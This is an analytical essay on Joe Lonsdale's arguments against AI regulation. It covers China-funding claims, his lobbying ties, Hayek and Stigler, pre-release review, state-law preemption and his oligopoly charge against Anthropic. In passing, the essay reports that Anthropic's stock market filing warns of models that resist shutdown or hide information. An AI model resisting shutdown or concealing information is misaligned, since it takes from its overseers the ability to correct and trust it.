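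The funding claim is harder to dismiss completely. *China Spending Billions to Stop AI, Data Centers in U.S* (Bond, 2026) relies on Sam Lyman, a former adviser to the Treasury secretary. Lyman points to a network of American nonprofits financed by Neville Roy Singham, an American in Shanghai with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and to more than $2 billion that foreign billionaires sent to groups now demanding moratoriums. Masley accepts that a billionaire aligned with the party funds fringe groups such as CodePink. He says these groups have begun to pay a bit more attention to data centers and have helped block them in one or two places.

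That is some evidence of influence, but it doesn't justify the headline on Bond's article. Foreign billionaires are not the Chinese government, and a group that wants a moratorium may have received its money for other work. Descriptions of the people involved are also imprecise. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI risk in April 2026, Bond called the senator's two Chinese guests senior officials, Leamer called them "CCP-affiliated academics" and Transformer called them scientists. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR, in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, that the tech millionaires who blame China have offered little direct evidence.

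Money on the industry's side is easier to trace. Transformer reports that Meta funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive, Doug Kelly, also accuses China of a coordinated push against data centers. Leamer's employer has ties to Leading the Future, whose super PAC files public financial reports.

Masley cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which registered voters were evenly split on having a data center nearby in August 2025, but 71 percent were against it and 21 percent in favor by May 2026. A few fringe groups and some comic strips seem unlikely to explain a change that large, though its size could make people suspect a campaign. People in the affected towns have more ordinary grievances, including water use, power demand and environmental harm, which Fu lists.

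Lonsdale considers the complaint about water false but takes those about energy and noise seriously. Even Cleo Paskal, an analyst who warned Fu that Beijing wants to make the division worse, called energy and water "definitely a real issue." China is most likely amplifying a quarrel that Americans started.

According to Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, the Justice Department warned in September 2026 that anyone who furthers a foreign power's "goals" in any public activity, including a demonstration, must notify the government. Klippenstein argues that the real targets are ordinary people. On his reading, a homeowner who opposes a data center could come under suspicion simply because Beijing would also like the project to fail.

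### The objection from interest

Critics question Lonsdale's motives in much the same way, with better documentation. Moore found that Cicero Action, the Cicero Institute's lobbying arm, works on defense procurement in Washington under the name American Phalanx. Procurement is the only issue on which it lobbies the federal government. It hires a firm called Anchor & Arrow, which also represents Palantir and many companies that 8VC has backed. Virginia business records show that Anchor & Arrow is another name for Arpinum, a company Lonsdale controls. The Cicero Institute paid Arpinum more than $11.4 million from 2021 through 2024, but that sum covers services and reimbursements, so it does not measure spending on defense lobbying. Noonan, who co-wrote the January 2025 essay, works for Anchor & Arrow and lobbies for Palantir on acquisition reform.

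Lonsdale described Noonan in the essay as someone who helps defense companies navigate the bureaucracy. But a congressional aide who heard from Lonsdale, American Phalanx and Palantir might easily think that three separate parties had reached the same view.

The wider objection is that the race framing is a lobbying tool. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Among many examples, the article cites a website, paid for by Andreessen Horowitz, that warned that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe the framing. It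 also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that is concerned with catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

The China argument predates the current dispute. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces how those companies used it against antitrust and privacy laws. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills could hurt the United States in its technology race with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to big technology companies. Meanwhile, China was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. This history is awkward for Lonsdale because he distrusts the big technology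 companies and warns of an AI oligopoly, while the China argument has served to protect such companies.

Still, Lonsdale's defense holdings don't make his case on procurement wrong. The Navy's frigate is late, and Steptoe and the Stimson Center agree that the purchasing system needs reform. By the same reasoning, Lonsdale should accept that Chinese propaganda about data centers does not refute complaints about electricity bills.

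Transformer also points out that China's main AI plan never mentions artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. This bears less on Lonsdale than on people who expect a race to artificial general intelligence, because the plan is quite close to the industrial race he describes. Transformer's comparison of AI with electricity is a better objection to his version, since many countries grew rich from electricity without having to win a race.

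Given Lonsdale's financial interests, he, his nonprofit and his companies should count as a single source on procurement. Readers also have reason to check his claims wherever he offers no evidence, as with the money on TikTok. His financial interests explain less about his views on frontier models, because he owns part of Anthropic yet opposes rules he thinks would help it.

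## The rules he rejects and the rules he would accept

Lonsdale draws on two economists to argue against regulating AI at home. He takes from Friedrich Hayek the idea that regulators cannot know enough to write good rules for AI, and from George Stigler the idea that their rules will end up serving the largest companies. He still accepts some rules, and a few of them are closer to the safety bills than his rhetoric suggests.

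### What regulators can know

In his February 2025 Fox News essay, Lonsdale blamed the state AI bills on a "pathology of planning." He cited Hayek's "knowledge problem," the argument that no central authority can gather the scattered information it would need to run a complex, changing system. Hayek made this argument in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society," using tin as an example. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. To get the same result, a planner would have to learn what each manufacturer could use instead, and most of that knowledge is local, unwritten and soon out of date.

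This argument is fairly strong against the bills Lonsdale had in mind. A legislature that lists "high-risk" uses of AI has to guess which products in hiring, lending and medicine will hurt people, and the products change faster than the list does.

The argument works less well against rules for frontier models. A handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge about these models, such as test results and security records, so a government mainly needs access to it. Prices don't help much either, since the price of a chatbot subscription doesn't reflect the risk that the model could help a stranger attack a hospital's network. Hayek also accepted general rules that bind everyone. In *The Road to Serfdom* he wrote that bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours are compatible with competition.

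Hayek's ideas are also hard to square with preemption, which moves decisions from fifty state capitals to one national capital. A reader who replied to Lonsdale's blog essay made nearly this point, noting that Illinois protected biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, before anyone else took the problem seriously. Lonsdale admits in the essay that he has no "total faith in the wisdom of Congress" but thinks fifty systems would be worse. That position is consistent if Congress mostly removes rules, but much less so if it writes detailed ones of its own.

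### Approval before release

The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration came from Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who used it publicly in the spring of 2026 to describe how Washington might vet new models. Fortune (2026) reported on May 5 that officials were discussing an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and officials, which would devise a formal review process. Britain already reviews frontier models, but Fortune called the plan a complete reversal for the U.S. administration.

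According to summaries of his CNBC interview that month, Lonsdale used the same comparison as a warning and objected that government review could become politicized. He had argued in 2025 that progressive activists had spent years building nonprofits whose people would staff any new AI agency, while the right had trained nobody for such jobs. He also criticized the real FDA for approving drugs too slowly, and wanted to repair it. Benzinga's *Palantir Co-Founder Joe Lonsdale Wants A FDA Overhaul* reports a July 2025 blog post in which he called the agency's systems "sluggish" and backed a plan to place AI engineers inside it.

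Economists often attribute slow drug approval to officials' incentives. An official who clears a harmful drug gets the blame, but hardly anyone notices the patients who suffer because a good drug arrived late. People reviewing AI models would face the same incentive, and their job would be harder, because a drug trial tests a stated use and a general-purpose model has no single use. There is still a good reason to check at least some models before release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company can withdraw a bad drug from pharmacies.

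Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, criticizes the analogy on different grounds. The FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comment, publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court, whereas the draft order that reached the president in May would have had the National Security Agency test frontier models in secret. Görgen, an adviser in Brazil's development ministry, wants more public accountability. Lonsdale does not campaign for that, but a secret review is much easier to politicize than a public one.

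Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks each spoke with Trump in the hours before he called off signing the draft. The fear is that politics will lead to the abuse of a review, but political pressure can evidently also stop one.

### Laws that punish outcomes

Lonsdale would leave most harms to criminal and civil law. He wrote in 2025 that defamation, fraud and revenge porn are already illegal, and that states can update their criminal codes to cover synthetic sexual images without setting up new bureaucracies. In the blog essay he called the laws he had in mind "outcome based." Such laws punish harms like fraud, whatever tool caused them, and do not regulate how anyone builds the tool.

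His example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which lets people sue when someone uses AI to imitate their voice without permission. It is a less clear-cut example than he suggests, because the act also applies to toolmakers. It makes it unlawful to distribute software whose primary purpose is to produce such imitations.

Outcome-based laws let a court look at what actually happened, which answers Hayek's objection. But they depend on the victim knowing about the harm. Federal law already forbids an employer to reject applicants because of their race, but an applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The notices required by Colorado's AI Act address that problem. Outcome-based laws also apply only after harm has occurred, which is too late for a disaster, and a company cannot pay for damage far beyond its assets.

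### Preemption and what would replace state law

Lonsdale bases preemption on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states. a16z traces the same argument to the Articles of Confederation, under which conflicting state policies threatened to split the country. Congress very probably has this power over AI services sold nationwide.

Lonsdale goes further and says that states generally may not restrict commerce from other states. The courts have been more permissive. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the pigs are raised in other states.

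He also asks readers to imagine an internet that was legal in South Dakota and illegal in North Dakota. Few state AI bills would do anything so drastic. A closer precedent is the requirement to tell customers about a data breach, which California introduced in 2002 and every other state later adopted in its own form. Companies complain that these laws differ, but American technology firms grew enormously under them.

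The more serious difficulty is that the essay presents a choice between a patchwork and "a coherent national standard," but then supports Ted Cruz's provision, which contained no standard. Ordinary criminal and civil law would have survived preemption, but state laws that try to prevent harm beforehand would have had no federal replacement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, went on Lonsdale's podcast in 2025 and argued for a federal standard, so the idea was familiar in Lonsdale's circle.

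### The narrower rules

According to summaries of his television appearances, Lonsdale would accept transparency rules for the very largest AI models and narrow security measures to keep powerful hacking models away from adversaries.

A federal version of California's SB 53 would fit the transparency rule's description quite closely. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, changed his position in a similar way. He opposed California's stricter SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, after new reasoning models had impressed him, so people who dislike licensing can evidently accept disclosure. Ball was also the guest on *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026), which discussed the White House's vetting plan.

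The security measures may be hard to keep narrow. Somebody has to test whether a model is a powerful hacking tool before anyone can restrict it, and the test is most useful before release. Testing before release is already a step toward the review Lonsdale opposes. He could answer that a test need not come with the power to block a release, but then a company could release a model that had failed.

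He told Bair that he wanted a way to audit the government's AI systems "in ways that they cannot get out of," with "they" referring to officials. This would affect Palantir, which sells software to government agencies, so the demand goes against his own financial interest, or could at least inconvenience his customers. He did not say who would do the auditing. In the same interview he supported protections for the neighbors of data centers beyond current zoning rules, including lower property taxes and power bills.

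Lonsdale is pushing legislation for health care "sandboxes," according to Podcast Digest's *Joe Lonsdale on AI, Defense, and American Optimism*. This would loosen existing rules, since a sandbox usually lets companies try a product under supervision while regulators relax some requirements. He thinks AI could quickly halve the cost of health care, and a sandbox trial would produce evidence on whether it can.

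### Who gains from regulation

Stigler, who taught at the University of Chicago, explained in 1971 why an industry might want to be regulated. A favorable rule is worth a great deal to a few firms and costs each voter very little, so only the firms organize. He listed subsidies, fixed prices and control over the entry of rivals among the favors an industry seeks. Lonsdale quotes Stigler's conclusion that an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit."

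Stigler began that sentence with "as a rule," which Lonsdale leaves out. Stigler also recognized that some regulation plainly burdens the industry it covers. His theory is therefore a reason to look at who lobbies for a particular rule, but it does not show that every rule helps incumbents.

Lonsdale's claim that the largest technology companies want a patchwork of state AI laws is poorly supported. He wrote in mid-2025 that they were "thrilled" at the prospect because only they could afford to comply. Smaller companies would find compliance harder to afford, but the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium on those laws. The moratorium would have removed any protection from competitors that the patchwork gave them.

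StationLM's *The Ezra Klein Show* lists Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as funders of the campaign against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. The campaign attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which Lonsdale co-founded.

Lawmakers can also spare small firms by setting a threshold. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. Lonsdale anticipated this reply in the Fox News essay, writing that even with exemptions "the compliance drag effectively cements the status quo." He doesn't explain how, but most likely a startup would outgrow the exemption, or its larger customers would not be exempt and would pass their duties on by contract. Both are plausible for Colorado's law, which in its 2024 form excused businesses with fewer than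 50 employees from some duties, but a medical startup would not reach SB 53's threshold by accident.

### The oligopoly charge and Anthropic

As part of his September 2026 warning about an oligopoly, according to Brock, Lonsdale criticized people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI for funding outside groups that want stronger regulation, which he thought could let a few leading companies shape the rules and entrench themselves. In the same session, he said it was hard to second-guess Anthropic, which he called the world's "highest-performing company" of recent years. Musk had also called for a slowdown that month, but Lonsdale reportedly named only OpenAI and Anthropic in his criticism. Lonsdale also has money in Musk's SpaceX.

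Some of the evidence supports him. By Görgen's account, Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes that Anthropic had focused on transparency laws, export controls and data about jobs because little else seemed possible, and that these are not enough. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) describes a long post on X in which he answered critics. The worry about capture extends beyond investors on the right. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in The New Republic, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for thinking that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

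Lonsdale asked two Anthropic employees, Sholto Douglas and Nicholas Marwell, about regulation and open models on his podcast. He released the episode a week after the Austin event but had recorded it in August, so neither guest was replying to the oligopoly charge. Huxiu published a Chinese translation as *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). In it, the Anthropic side strongly supports open-source models and proposes that society set thresholds for how capable released models may be. The same safety threshold would apply to open and closed models, and people could do as they liked below it.

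The same standard would still be harder for open models to meet. A regulator might approve a closed model because the company can monitor and patch it after release, which isn't possible with an open model. Marwell also argued against distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. A single training run may eventually cost $10 billion to $1 trillion, and a rival who can copy the result in a week or two pays none of that. A ban on distillation would protect both the American lead and Anthropic's revenue.

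Lonsdale could accept Douglas's answer on a slowdown. Douglas saw no acceptable case in which the United States slowed down while China continued, and said that any real slowdown would need full coordination among parties who could trust one another.

Anthropic's warnings are difficult to explain entirely as a way to win favorable rules. According to Huxiu's introduction, the company also warns investors in its stock market filing of catastrophic or even existential risks, including models that resist shutdown or hide information. Lawyers like to list every conceivable risk in such a document, but these are alarming things to tell potential investors.

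Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, further complicates the charge. In the commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the safety advocate Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the bill was better than passing nothing, because it would have preempted so much state law. Lonsdale and the company he accuses therefore want something similar on preemption. The capture argument should make him suspicious of that part of the bill too.

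Lonsdale's small stake in Anthropic would gain value if the labs became an oligopoly, which lends his warning some credibility but doesn't settle whether he is right. He also has a financial reason to oppose an oligopoly, because most of his work is in companies that use AI, and they would pay more if only two or three firms sold the best models.

### What Washington did

On July 1, 2025, the Senate rejected the version of preemption Lonsdale supported, voting 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out of the budget bill. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which passed the ELVIS Act, sponsored the amendment, so Lonsdale's assurance that such laws were safe had not persuaded her.

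In December 2025, Trump used an executive order to try to limit some state AI regulation without Congress. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to attach conditions to some of the states' remaining broadband money. The funding conditions resemble the approach Lonsdale had endorsed, but his constitutional argument covered only the powers of Congress.

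The White House then asked Congress for a law in its National Policy Framework of March 20, 2026, which the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes as a sweeping set of legislative recommendations. Congress still had not passed a general AI law by early December.

Lonsdale got much of what he wanted on frontier models. Görgen points out that the order Trump refused to sign on May 21 was already voluntary. It would have given the government voluntary access to certain frontier models for 90 days before launch, had the Treasury convene a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump nevertheless said it "could have been a blocker," and Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory.

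The voluntary order that Trump did sign in June seems to allow less time. Sacks described a 30-day review period in an interview with Fox. The difference matters for the China argument because a 90-day wait could use up nearly all of the American lead in public models. But a company would lose the full 90 days only if it could otherwise have launched the model the day it finished it.

By December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors, under commitments that are also voluntary. This is close to the light, targeted approach that Lonsdale favors. He takes an interest in private testing, and in October he hosted the head of Vals AI, a company that evaluates frontier models, on his podcast. Stigler's warning could still apply if Washington later made such audits a condition of federal contracts, because a small developer would then have to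 pay for a process that six far larger companies had agreed to first.
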